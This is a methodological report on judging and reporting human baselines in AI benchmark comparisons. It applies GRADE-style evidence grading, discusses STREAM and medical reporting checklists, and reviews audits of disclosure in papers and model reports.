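The grades in this example are illustrative and are not official GRADE ratings. *GRADE* is a method for evidence about health care, and *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* asks anyone who uses it to keep to the GRADE Working Group's definitions. In this example, every claim starts at high, wherever its baseline comes from, and each fault counts only once.

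**GPT-4 outperforms most first-time candidates on the bar exam.** The evidence for this claim is graded low. It uses existing exam data, and Martínez's estimate puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates. The grade drops one level for risk of bias, because GPT-4's testers marked its essays themselves and generous marking would favour the model. It drops another level for indirectness, because GPT-4 took a simulated exam and Martínez had to reconstruct the spread of candidates' scores from published statistics. It doesn't drop for imprecision, since the averages come from official data on a large exam, or for inconsistency, since the differences between comparison groups have known causes.

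**Claude Opus 5.5 uses experimental computing time more efficiently than human experts.** This claim relies on TasteVal's new human baseline. TasteVal compares the best human attempts with the model's average, which favours the humans, so the comparison doesn't weaken the evidence for the claim. The model's refusal to do one task doesn't weaken it either, because it barely affected the result. The human participants were the kind of experts the claim refers to, and the tasks tested the skill it names.

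Imprecision lowers the grade by one level. The interval for the model's advantage, 1.15 to 4.37 times, leaves out the uncertainty in the experts' results. The interval would include 1, meaning no advantage, if its lower end were just 20% further from the estimate of 2.3 on a logarithmic scale. The model's advantage also varies enormously between tasks. This could count as inconsistency, but it is already the main reason the interval is wide, so it does not lower the grade again. The grade is moderate.

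**Gemini Ultra outperforms human experts on MMLU.** The model scored 90.0%, compared with a projected expert score of 89.8%. The claim loses two levels for indirectness, because the projection uses successful exam candidates in place of experts and questions from their exams in place of MMLU's. It loses at least one more for risk of bias, because the projection is partly guesswork, and another for imprecision, because the lead is only 0.2 points. Three reductions already bring the grade to very low, so the fourth doesn't change it.

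### How the wording changes

GRADE reviewers use wording that reflects how certain the evidence is. In an example from Schünemann and colleagues, probiotics "probably" reduce diarrhoea in children under five who are taking antibiotics, where the certainty of the evidence is moderate, and "may" reduce it in older children, where the certainty is low.

Adding "may" to a claim is a poor remedy for many faults in human baselines. Suppose a team recruits 15 experts at one university and a model beats them. If the team writes "The model may exceed experts", readers learn that there is doubt but not what it is about. "The model exceeded these 15 experts under this protocol" is more informative, and the evidence for it could be very strong. Because the team no longer needs to show that the 15 resemble other experts, most of the indirectness disappears, and so does the imprecision from testing only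 a few people.

Li recommends narrowing claims in this way and pairing each one with a stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support. For the three examples, the result might be:

| Original claim | Wording the evidence supports | Stronger claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 outperforms most first-time bar candidates | GPT-4's multiple-choice score was probably higher than most first-time candidates' | GPT-4 writes better legal essays than most of them |
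| Claude Opus 5.5 uses experimental computing time more efficiently than experts | Opus 5.5 probably needs less computing time than comparable experts on tasks like TasteVal's | Opus 5.5 is a better AI researcher than they are |
| Gemini Ultra outperforms experts on MMLU | Gemini Ultra's score was close to a rough estimate of what experts would score | Gemini Ultra outperforms experts, or experts outperform it |

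Narrowing the bar exam claim to the multiple-choice half raises its grade from low to moderate, because the claim no longer depends on how the essays were marked and Martínez reproduced GPT-4's score on that half. No experts took the MMLU test, so the MMLU claim can't be strengthened by limiting it to the experts who were tested.

Li distinguishes what a sentence states from what a title, chart or press release leads readers to believe. Changing one sentence may therefore not be enough, since a paper could have "these 15 experts" in its results section and still have "superhuman" in its title. In that case, the grade should apply to the title's claim too, because many readers will see only the title.

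### Should new baselines start with an advantage?

If graders copied GRADE's starting levels, they might start new baselines at high and reused ones at low. A test of eight children of colleagues would then drop from high to low, losing one level because the children come from similar homes and another because there are only eight of them. The PISA results are far more representative, but they would also be graded low, because they would start at that level and stay there even if graders found no faults.

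The three grades above rank the new baseline first and the projected one last, but other examples don't follow that order. SimpleBench's baseline is also new, yet under the earlier assumptions about how much individual scores vary, the interval for people's lead over Claude Fable runs from about −6 to +10 points. If a 5-point difference is important, that interval includes important leads for both sides, so the claim that people beat Fable loses two levels for imprecision alone. RTE's human score is projected, but it comes from a random sample of the test's questions, so extending it to the rest reduces certainty very little.

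When information is missing about what instructions people received or whose answers the original researchers excluded, a grader should report a range of levels, because the grader can't deduct levels for faults that nobody can see. There is some reason to be more cautious about reused baselines, since the team that copies a score often can't find out these details, but a new study that omits them should also get a range.

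### How much graders disagree

GRADE leaves a good deal to judgement. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues compare three reviews that used different rules for when a study's overall risk of bias is high. One required a single high-risk item, another two out of seven, and the third three out of eight. A study with two high-risk items would be at high risk overall under the first two rules and at low risk under the third. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two items reasonable and more than two questionable, but they doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias.

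Rules for indirectness also vary. *Effects of acute, subacute, and chronic exercise on plasma s-Klotho levels*, a review of exercise studies, lowers the rating by two levels whenever indirectness has more than one source. A grader who followed that rule and counted the simulated bar exam and the reconstructed scores as separate sources would lower the rating of the GPT-4 claim from low to very low.

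Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, recommends that two people grade the evidence independently and then agree on any reductions in the grade. This catches careless mistakes, but two people from the same team may share assumptions.

Naik and colleagues used language models as judges and measured how repeatable their grades were. When the judges reassessed the same evidence, 27 of 30 agent releases got the same level, but only 11 of 22 did when the judges saw a different set of evidence. Human graders may behave differently, but the result suggests that teams should agree on which documents everyone will read before they debate the scale. For a human baseline, these would include the paper, the test instructions, the rules for excluding participants and the individual answers.

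### One grade or a profile?

A single grade doesn't show what is wrong. "Very low" could mean that a team tested too few people, tested the wrong people or tested nobody. GRADE's categories also combine problems that are worth separating, since indirectness can concern the people, the items or the skill. An alternative is a profile, which rates each of the five premises behind a claim that a model outperforms people:

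| Premise | GPT-4, bar exam | Opus 5.5, TasteVal | Gemini Ultra, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people represent those in the claim | Moderate: reconstructed scores | Strong | Weak: exam candidates stand in for experts |
| People and model faced the same items | Moderate: simulated exam | Strong | Weak: scores from other exams |
| Conditions were comparable | Weak: unofficial essay marking | Strong: any mismatch favours people | Weak: no experts took the test |
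| The human score is precise enough | Strong | Moderate: few tasks | Weak: partly guesswork |
| The test measures the skill in the claim | Strong for exam performance | Strong for choosing experiments | Strong for answering MMLU questions |

The profile shows what to do next. Trained examiners could mark GPT-4's essays again, Jaffe and Sherburn could add tasks, and someone would have to test experts on MMLU to learn how well they do. The profile also helps readers with different purposes, since someone who cares only about multiple-choice questions can ignore the essay marking. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) similarly separates evidence about bias in AI systems, with one hierarchy for whether a system works as its designers intended and another for whether it remains reliable in use.

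But readers have to combine the five ratings themselves, and they may do it badly. Averaging them is a mistake because the argument needs every premise. Looking only at the weakest one can mislead too. If each premise has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is only

$$0.9^5\approx 0.59.$$

Five small doubts can therefore weaken a claim almost as much as one premise with a 50% chance of failing. But the claim can still be true when a premise fails. If the participants were stronger than the experts the claim refers to and the model still beat them, the conclusion is safer than the profile suggests.

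Combining the strength of a result and the strength of its evidence in one number can also hide which of the two is weak. In AgentStripes, a safeguard with the top rating that appears only in documentation earns a credit of 0.50, and one rated adequate that assessors found in the code earns 0.47. The scores are nearly equal, but a developer would need to fix different things. Naik and colleagues therefore report the ratings and the evidence levels separately, in addition to the combined score.

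Evaluators can publish both a grade and a profile for a human baseline, as GRADE reviewers do for medical evidence. Those reviewers prepare a detailed evidence profile, then a summary table with one grade per outcome and a note explaining each reduction. For human baselines, the profile could be the main record, with the grade for readers who need a quick answer. A grade published without its reasons would be worse than a profile alone, because nobody could check it or update it when better data arrived.

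### Can a large gap make up for a weak baseline?

GRADE allows reviewers to raise the grade of non-randomised studies when the effect is large. They consider adding one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two if it changes the risk more than fivefold. For example, the odds of sudden infant death are about 4.5 times as high for babies who sleep on their fronts as for those who sleep on their backs. Modelling studies suggest that hidden differences between groups are unlikely to produce effects this large. Guyatt and colleagues limit the rule to rigorous studies that have not already lost a level for bias.

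The thresholds themselves don't transfer to test scores, because the size of a gap depends on whether we count correct or wrong answers. If people score 90% and a model scores 95%, the model has only 1.06 times as many correct answers, which is a trivial difference, but half as many wrong answers, which might justify a higher grade. Also, no one has done the equivalent modelling to establish how large an error in a human baseline could plausibly be.

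A grader can apply the same reasoning without a fixed ratio by working out how wrong the baseline would have to be to reverse the conclusion, then comparing that with the errors that known faults have caused. The human score on SimpleBench would have to be 42 points too high for o1-preview to equal people. HumanVQA's four viewing conditions changed human accuracy by 14 points, and Epoch AI's projection for o4-mini on FrontierMath was off by 18. Two human scores on V* differed by 38 points, which is close to 42, but the likely cause was how small visual details were displayed, which isn't a problem for written questions. People's lead over o1-preview is therefore safe, but their lead over Claude Fable would be reversed if the human score were even 2 points too high.

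The same method strengthens some claims based on projections. GPT-3 would have matched experts on MMLU only if the estimate of expert performance were 46 points too high. Strict GRADE rules would still keep the claim that GPT-3 fell short of experts at "very low" because the estimate relies on guesswork. That seems too harsh. A grader could reasonably raise the rating if they stated how large an error would reverse the claim and why an error that large was implausible.

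However, a large gap between model and human scores can't compensate for a fault that could produce a gap of any size. If a model had memorised a test's answers during training, a 40-point lead over people would be no better evidence of skill than a 4-point lead.

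## What an evaluation paper should report about its human baseline

Readers can judge a human baseline only if evaluators explain where it came from. The most specific guidance on what to explain is in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to model reports, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Very little of its guidance on human baselines is specific to chemistry or biology, so evaluators in other fields can use it too.

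### STREAM's criteria for a human baseline

Three of STREAM's 28 criteria apply when a report includes a human baseline. Each has a minimum level, worth half a point, and a full level, worth one point:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How many there were; experts' fields and their education or experience, or a description of non-experts | How the team recruited them; any likely sampling bias |
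| Results | The average, or another suitable statistic | A measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% interval; the reason for any unusual statistic; important differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed; resources such as internet access | Incentives; time people actually spent; problems such as poor motivation |

A report that omits any part of the minimum gets no points for that criterion, even if it includes everything in the last column.

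A paper can meet all three minimums with one sentence, such as "Twelve virologists with PhDs averaged 62% in eight hours with internet access." Readers would still not know whether all twelve came from one laboratory, how precise the 62% is, whether the model answered the same questions, or how hard the virologists tried.

The standard includes invented sample text that covers these points. It describes 15 experts with 4 to 28 years' experience, 13 of them based in the United States. They earned $200 an hour, plus up to $200 for a high score. They had eight hours and could use the internet but not AI, and 14 of them rated their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. They spent an average of 7.5 minutes on each question. The time people actually spend is worth reporting because they may use very little of a generous limit, as they did in HumanVQA.

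In the sample text, the experts average 62%, with a 95% interval of 51.7–72.3%. A fictional model elsewhere in this report averages 47.3%, with an interval of 42.1–52.5%. If both took the same test, the interval for the difference between them would run from about 3 to 26 points, so the experts would have done better. A reader might still think the difference could be due to chance, because the two original intervals overlap slightly. Readers can calculate the interval for the difference only if the paper gives both intervals.

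They also need to know what each interval covers. The model's interval is based on ten runs of the full test, but the sample text doesn't specify whether the experts' interval accounts for the choice of people, the choice of questions or both. STREAM doesn't require this detail but should, because an interval that ignores one of these sources of error can be far too narrow.

When a developer uses a human baseline as a safety threshold, the report must also give the scores that would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and state whether the developer chose them before or after running the test. For example, a developer might register in advance that a model scoring below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, probably lacks the capability. A developer that set the threshold after seeing the result could choose whichever human score made its model look safe.

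### Baselines that another team collected

STREAM requires the model report itself to include all these details, even if another team collected the baseline and described it elsewhere. Citing the original paper earns no credit. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place, so that important information doesn't "slip through the cracks".

The rule also makes developers check whether a published baseline fits their own test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart of results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They note that one pair of scores came from different versions of a virology test: the experts had to select every correct answer to each question, while the model had to pick only one. This can make a large difference. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when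 it had to pick one answer and 44% when it had to find them all, although the questions had also changed slightly. Having to describe how the tests differed would probably lead a developer to find such a mismatch, which is easy to miss when copying the experts' score with a citation.

A team that reuses a baseline can't report what the original researchers never published. If the original paper omits the time limit, the team can't meet even the minimum for reporting testing conditions. They can still state that the time limit is unknown, which is more useful than leaving it out because it tells readers that nobody can check whether people had long enough.

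### When there is no human baseline

STREAM lets developers omit a human baseline if they give a reason and another way to interpret the model's score. The reason can be that testing people would be too expensive, illegal, unsafe or uninformative (for example, because weaker models already score far above experts). For full credit, the report must support the reason with details such as a cost estimate or legal advice. In one invented example, American export controls would have restricted who could take part and added 6 to 12 months for approvals.

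The other way to interpret the score is to compare it with another model's. This works well for a small developer whose model is weaker than one that people already consider safe, but badly for the strongest models, because each may be only slightly better than the last even as their abilities become dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues call this a "ratcheting" effect.

A developer can also ask experts which scores would be worrying. In the sample text, eight biosecurity experts use a modified Delphi process, in which panellists typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. After three rounds, they agree that a score of 45–65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. For full credit, a report must justify its reference point and describe the main uncertainties.

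This kind of threshold is the panel's judgment of how much capability is dangerous. Like an exam's pass mark, it doesn't measure how well anyone performs, so it isn't a human baseline. If a model scores 70%, the developer can report that it passed the panel's threshold for high concern, but not that it outperformed experts, who might average 50% or 85% on the same questions. Two panels could agree about what experts would score but set different thresholds because one is more cautious, and testing more people wouldn't settle that disagreement.

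If the developer instead asks the panel what experts would score, the answer is a projected baseline, which later testing could check. A report should therefore state the question the panel answered. It should also give the range of first-round answers, because agreement in the third round may partly reflect panellists adjusting their answers towards one another's.

### What Cowley and colleagues add

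Cowley and colleagues (2022) wrote *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* for machine-learning researchers with little training in psychology. They were concerned about claims that AI had surpassed people on tests such as SuperGLUE. Some of the papers behind the human scores used in these claims didn't report how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, how much scores varied or exactly what participants had to do. A claim about image classification was based on one human annotator.

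Cowley and colleagues' recommendations overlap with STREAM's but cover more of the study itself. They advise researchers to run a pilot, include questions to detect inattentive participants, and randomize the order of trials. Members of the research team shouldn't serve as participants, because they know how the task is supposed to work. Besides accuracy, researchers should report how long people took and what kinds of mistakes they made. Cowley and colleagues also recommend collecting information on participants' backgrounds and equipment, along with their ratings of the task's difficulty.

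One study tested how people learn from a single example. Participants saw five examples from each of five classes of computer-generated objects, and one example from a new class. They then had to sort six more objects into the right classes. The objects were artificial so that people couldn't draw on past experience, and blurred reminders of each class reduced the need to memorise.

| Accuracy on hard trials | Classes with five examples | New class with one example |
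|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 70.4% |
| Algorithm | 79.6% | 36.7% |

These results show why one overall score can mislead. Assuming each trial contained one object from each class, as the design suggests, people averaged 71.7% on the hard trials and the algorithm averaged 72.5%. Reporting only these averages would have made the two look roughly equal, although the algorithm was far worse at the skill the study was designed to test.

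The study also shows why researchers should release individual answers. The 95% interval for the 71.9% is 71.4–72.4%, about as narrow as it would be if every answer came from a different person. But the answers came from 134 people, who completed about 75 trials each. If answers from the same person had a correlation of even 0.05, the interval should be about three times as wide. The correction wouldn't change the conclusion here, and anyone can make it because Cowley and colleagues published their data. They don't report how many people failed the quality checks, so readers can't tell how selective the checks were.

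### What medical guidelines require

Medicine has had reporting checklists for decades, and several now cover AI. The AI checklists contain surprisingly little about the people whose performance researchers compare with a model's.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 detailed items. According to one, researchers should specify how they compared performance with that of "other LLMs, humans, and other benchmarks or standards", but the item doesn't cover who the humans were or what conditions they worked under. The guideline requires much more detail about people who grade a model's answers when grading is subjective. Researchers must report the graders' qualifications, instructions and relevant demographics, and how often they agreed.

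Suppose twelve doctors and a model answer the same clinical questions, and three other doctors grade all the answers. Under these items, the paper must describe the three graders in detail but could cover the twelve doctors who answered in a sentence about method. Yet a claim that the model outperforms doctors depends just as much on who those twelve were.

The same imbalance appears in a guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) developed it with more than 240 people, as they describe in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Diagnostic accuracy studies compare a test with a reference standard, the best available evidence of whether a patient has the disease. For an AI system that reads scans, the reference standard might be a biopsy, and radiologists who read the same scans would be a comparison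 group. None of the 40 items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* is specifically about such a group.

Researchers could fill this gap by treating the radiologists as a second diagnostic test. They would describe the readings in enough detail for others to repeat them, disclose what clinical information the radiologists had, and report the uncertainty in the radiologists' accuracy estimates. The checklist already includes all these items for the AI system.

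*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) includes an item on comparison with clinically relevant benchmarks, and separate items on annotators and human evaluators. Two of its other requirements would be useful for human baselines. It requires papers to report when a dataset became public, because a model may have seen it in training. It also requires them to report who wrote the prompts and how many attempts they made, which would help readers compare the effort put into the model with the effort put into the human baseline.

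Medical papers should make clear what they mean by "baseline." *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* asks researchers to identify the baseline for comparison, meaning the best existing solution, which could be another algorithm rather than human performance.

These guidelines are most helpful on ethics and access to data. Gallifant and colleagues ask researchers to name the committee that approved the study, describe how participants gave consent and state whether the data are available. They also ask researchers who study existing models to cite the developer's information or state that none is available, a sensible rule that teams reusing a human baseline could also follow.

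### Details that depend on the baseline's origin

Every report should name the reference population, the questions people answered and the statistic it uses. The other details depend on how the team obtained the baseline:

| Origin | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Reused | Original source; version of the test; access to the data; conversions; differences between the two tests |
| New | Full protocol; exclusions; individual results |
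| Projected | Measured inputs; assumptions; range; any check against known results |

**Reused baselines.** The version matters because a benchmark's makers may later correct or remove questions. Readers also need every step of any conversion, and CogArena's paper leaves one out. A complete entry might read:

> *This example is invented.* The human baseline for version 1.1 of this chemistry test (120 questions) is 71%, with a 95% interval of 66–76% that accounts for the sampling of students. We computed it from the answers of 64 third-year students whom another university tested in 2023. They averaged 66% on version 1.0, which had 150 questions, and we rescored their answers without the 30 questions that version 1.1 omits. The students' answers are public, and our code is in the supplement. The students saw molecules as drawings, while the model received them as text. The students had two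 hours, a calculator and no internet access. The original paper does not report whether any students were excluded.

A model that scored 68% on version 1.1 would be behind these students, but a team that copied the 66% from the original paper would report that it was ahead.

**New baselines.** The protocol should include the exact instructions and the display, including whether people could zoom in on fine detail, as Kang and colleagues recommend. The team should also give the number of people who started, the number whose results it used, and the score with everyone included. For example:

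> *This example is invented.* Thirty pharmacists answered the same 80 questions as the model and averaged 74%. The 95% interval is 68–80% and allows for the choice of both people and questions. Individual scores ranged from 52% to 91%. We recruited the pharmacists through two professional associations and paid them $90, plus $1 per correct answer. They had two hours and typically used 70 minutes. They could use the same drug reference as the model, but not AI. Thirty-four people started. Under rules set in advance, we excluded three who left most questions blank and one whose screen recording showed a chatbot. With all 34 included, the average is 71%. The supplement contains the instructions and each person's answers.

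A model that scored 73% would be slightly behind the average with these exclusions and slightly ahead without them. Both differences are well within the margin of error, so the paper shouldn't claim that the model is behind or ahead.

**Projected baselines.** When a paper projects its human baseline, readers need to know which numbers came from people and which came from assumptions. They also need to know how the projection compared with any known result it was checked against, and to see a range for the baseline that reflects that comparison.

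> *Invented example.* We estimate that structural engineers would score 66% on this 400-question test, with a plausible range of 54–70%. None has taken the full test. Twenty engineers answered 50 of the questions, scoring 80% on the 40 routine ones and 45% on the 10 advanced ones. We weighted these scores to match the full test, which is 60% routine and 40% advanced. This assumes that the unused questions in each group are as hard as the ones we used. The same method gave an estimate of 71% for a model that scored 63% on the full test. The range allows 4 points either way for sampling error and another 8 at the lower end in case we overestimated the engineers' score by a similar amount.

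If the results table listed only the 66%, a model that scored 68% would seem to have beaten engineers. The range doesn't support that claim, so the paper should report the range wherever it reports the estimate.

### Cost, privacy and hazardous content

Checklists take time to complete, and a long one may go unused. A review of AI guidelines in healthcare, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, lists the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the burden by asking mainly for information that a careful evaluator would already have. When they wrote sample answers, they found a few sentences were enough for many criteria. The section on human baselines in their template is about two short paragraphs long.

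Measuring a human baseline costs far more than describing one. Hourly pay alone for the 15 experts in the sample text could reach $24,000. That cost may be a good reason not to measure a baseline, but a paper that includes one should still report how it was made. The details are easy to record during the study, and some, such as how long each person spent on a question, are impossible to recover afterwards.

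Privacy is a stronger objection, especially to publishing individual results. The 15 experts in the sample text include only two virologists, and three of the 15 have served on committees that oversee dangerous research. Colleagues might recognise someone from these details combined and learn that they scored badly. A team can avoid most of this risk by publishing participants' backgrounds only as totals for the whole group and releasing the answers separately under random ID numbers. Other researchers could still recompute the average, the interval and the score on any subset of questions. They couldn't compare scores between specialities, so the team should publish those comparisons itself where the groups are large enough.

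Before participants agree to take part, the team should tell them what it will publish. Cowley and colleagues also ask researchers to let people withdraw their consent without penalty, but nobody can recall data that others have already downloaded. The consent form should therefore give a date after which participants can no longer have their answers removed from public files. If even anonymous answers are too revealing, the team can let approved researchers analyse them under an agreement instead of publishing them.

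Some test content is too dangerous to publish. STREAM allows developers to leave out sensitive details without losing credit if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. The model report must say that they have done so and include a statement from that body about what it reviewed. Developers can also black out parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

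Developers should rarely need this exception for the human baseline. The number of experts, their pay and their time limit are almost never hazardous to publish, even when the questions may be, such as those about modifying a pathogen. Scores for individual questions might be hazardous if they showed which steps experts find hardest. In that case, the developer could publish each person's total score and have the outside body check the rest.

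An attestation's value depends on what it covers. Readers learn very little from "We reviewed the human study." A useful attestation would confirm that the reviewers saw the instructions and individual answers, recalculated the average and checked the exclusions. It should also disclose whether the developer paid for the review. Even with a good attestation, readers can't try a different analysis, so they have to trust the reviewers' judgement as well as their honesty.

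### Full marks for a weak baseline

STREAM's three criteria for human baselines measure disclosure, as do BetterBench's points for human performance, so nobody should cite high marks on either as evidence that a baseline is good. A team could test eight children of colleagues, describe everything accurately and get full marks on all three STREAM criteria. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the STREAM standard even if the evaluation is highly flawed.

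A more serious problem is that a report can look complete when it isn't. STREAM tries to prevent this by asking concrete questions, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than a vague one about how the developer made the test. But some requirements, such as disclosing a likely sampling bias, apply only where relevant. If a developer recruits all its experts from one laboratory and doesn't say so, an outside scorer may have no way to notice the omission.

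Scorers can also disagree about what a report discloses. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an earlier study in which two trained reviewers checked published medical trials against CONSORT, the standard checklist for such trials. They agreed completely on explicit items, such as who was eligible to take part. On two items that required judgement, their kappa scores were only 0.53 and 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Reed and colleagues found that applying STREAM also required some subjective judgement, so they discussed each rating as a group and invited the developers to object.

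Requests for numbers leave less room for disagreement. Two scorers can easily agree on whether a paper gives the number of people who started, the number whose results it used and the reason for each exclusion, but they might disagree on whether it "adequately describes exclusions".

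## What papers and model reports disclose in practice

Researchers have audited publications that compare AI with people, including benchmark papers, developers' model reports and medical studies. Many leave out basic facts about the people tested, such as how many there were.

### Benchmarks of questions about pictures

Before running the HumanVQA experiment, Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced visual question-answering benchmarks to see how other teams reported their human baselines. The benchmarks were those included in VLMEvalKit, a software toolkit for testing models on images, as of January 2026. For each paper, they recorded whether it had a human baseline, how many people took part, how accurate those people were and how they viewed the images. They used a language model to help find the relevant passages and checked every entry by hand.

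Fifty-two papers had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of participants, so only about a fifth of the papers gave both. One paper stated a time limit for participants, and one gave the screen resolution.

A benchmark that only ranks models against one another doesn't need a human baseline, and leaving it out matters only when someone calls a model "human-level" on that benchmark. Leaving out the number of participants is harder to excuse, because readers then can't tell whether a score of 90% came from one annotator or fifty. Of the 47 papers that reported human accuracy, 40 put it above 70%, and many used it to justify the benchmark. A high human score helps to make that case, so readers have good reason to ask how the team obtained it.

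Kang and colleagues stress that these gaps in documentation don't show that the studies were poor. The original teams may have tested people carefully, but nobody can recover their protocols from the papers. Disclosing a detail also doesn't make a score easy to reproduce. The only paper that gave its screen resolution was the one that introduced V*, and the V* human score was the furthest from what Kang and colleagues measured.

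In their experiment, viewing time affected accuracy far more than picture size did, which suggests that leaving the time limit out of a report matters more than leaving out the picture size. But few benchmark teams would limit people to a glimpse, so unstated time limits probably distort most published scores by less than the experiment would suggest. For tests of fine detail, the display may well matter more than the viewing time.

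### Three model reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues compared the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Two analysts independently rated most of the tests, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three researchers then settled disagreements together, by majority vote if necessary. They had all helped write STREAM, so they understood its criteria but were not neutral judges of whether those criteria were the right ones. Their published spreadsheet lets others check the reasons for each rating.

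The developers released their reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone ignored it. The comparison covers unusually good reports, because Reed and colleagues chose them partly for their detail. Some other companies had published no report for their leading model, or too little to compare.

All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with problems in laboratory protocols. They disclosed different parts of what a reader would need in order to compare the model with experts:

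| Detail reported for the virology test | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence interval for the model | No | No | Yes |

A reader of any one report therefore had either a human score or the model's margin of error, but never both.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for six tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The experts had answered a harder version of the virology test, which makes the model look better than it should on that test. The comparison still matters for safety because Reed and colleagues regard a score below expert level as a natural reason to rule out a risk, and the model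 was not clearly below that level on any of the six tests.

Under STREAM, developers should also explain how their version of a test differs from the standard one. OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer version of the virology test, on which o3 did no better than the older o1. On the harder version, o3 later beat o1 by 9 points, an improvement that had not shown up on the easier one. Reed and colleagues praise the same report for clearly explaining that OpenAI had changed ProtocolQA, another test about laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended answers. Readers can then see that they shouldn't compare the new results with those of experts who had options to choose from.

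STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as the separate sets for reports with and without a human baseline. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23 criteria, of which at least one report fully or partly met 16. No report met nearly as many on any single test. The o3 report fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, while the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 on any test.

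None of the reports met the other seven criteria, and two of those affect human comparisons directly. Without a full account of how the developer prompted and equipped the model, readers can't compare the effort put into the model with the effort put into the experts. If a developer doesn't state in advance which results would change its conclusion, it can decide after the test whether outscoring experts matters.

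### Model reports since then

Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) indexes what companies disclose about tests for dangerous abilities. It lists human baselines among the details in an Anthropic system card (another name for a model report). Readers can learn from such an entry that a comparison exists, but they would still need to know who the experts were and what conditions they worked under.

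OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) includes the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which the o3 report included more than a year earlier. Keeping the same test makes it easier to compare models and lets a developer reuse one set of expert scores. But those scores remain a fair baseline only while the questions and grading stay the same. Readers of the latest report can't assume that they have, so developers need to describe the human comparison afresh in each report.

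The other card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), distinguishes the July and August versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI put the August versions in ChatGPT but kept the July versions in ChatGPT Work and its coding tool, Codex. If experts had been compared only with a July version, the result might not apply to the model most ChatGPT users now have. Labelling versions by month lets readers notice such a mismatch.

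There is also evidence that companies have become less open overall. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases. The index covers transparency in general, so it could fall even while companies' descriptions of human baselines improved. Rating the latest system cards against STREAM's baseline criteria would test the disclosure of human baselines more directly.

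### Academic papers that test language models

*Frontier Lag* (May 2026, revised in September) is mainly about academic papers. Gringras and Salahshoor began with 112,303 records dated January 2022 to April 2026 from OpenAlex, a database of research publications. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to identify from titles and abstracts 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine and law. They also used it to record whether each paper had a human comparison group and whether its conclusion was about particular models or about AI in general.

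In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the strongest model available at the time of testing on Epoch's capability index. That is a larger gap than Claude Opus 4.5's 7.9-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about AI in general. A paper may therefore conclude that "AI" does worse than doctors after testing a model well behind the best one available.

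The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the test date. Where it was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions had used weaker models than papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a 95% interval that included zero.

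Human comparison groups enter the published results only as part of a combined measure. A paper fails this measure if three things are true:

- its best model was at least 12 points behind the strongest one available;
- it fell short on how it set up the model or reported the settings;
- its abstract drew a conclusion about AI in general and it had no human comparison group.

Of the 8,921 papers that the researchers could classify in fields where they expected a human comparison, 790 (8.9%) failed. Under a looser rule, where either a general conclusion or a missing comparison group was enough for the third part, 36.8% failed. The 8.9% is only a minimum for the share of papers without a human comparison, and the 36.8% doesn't measure that share. All 790 papers lacked a comparison, as far as the language model could tell, but many others may have lacked one too and passed because they tested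 a recent model.

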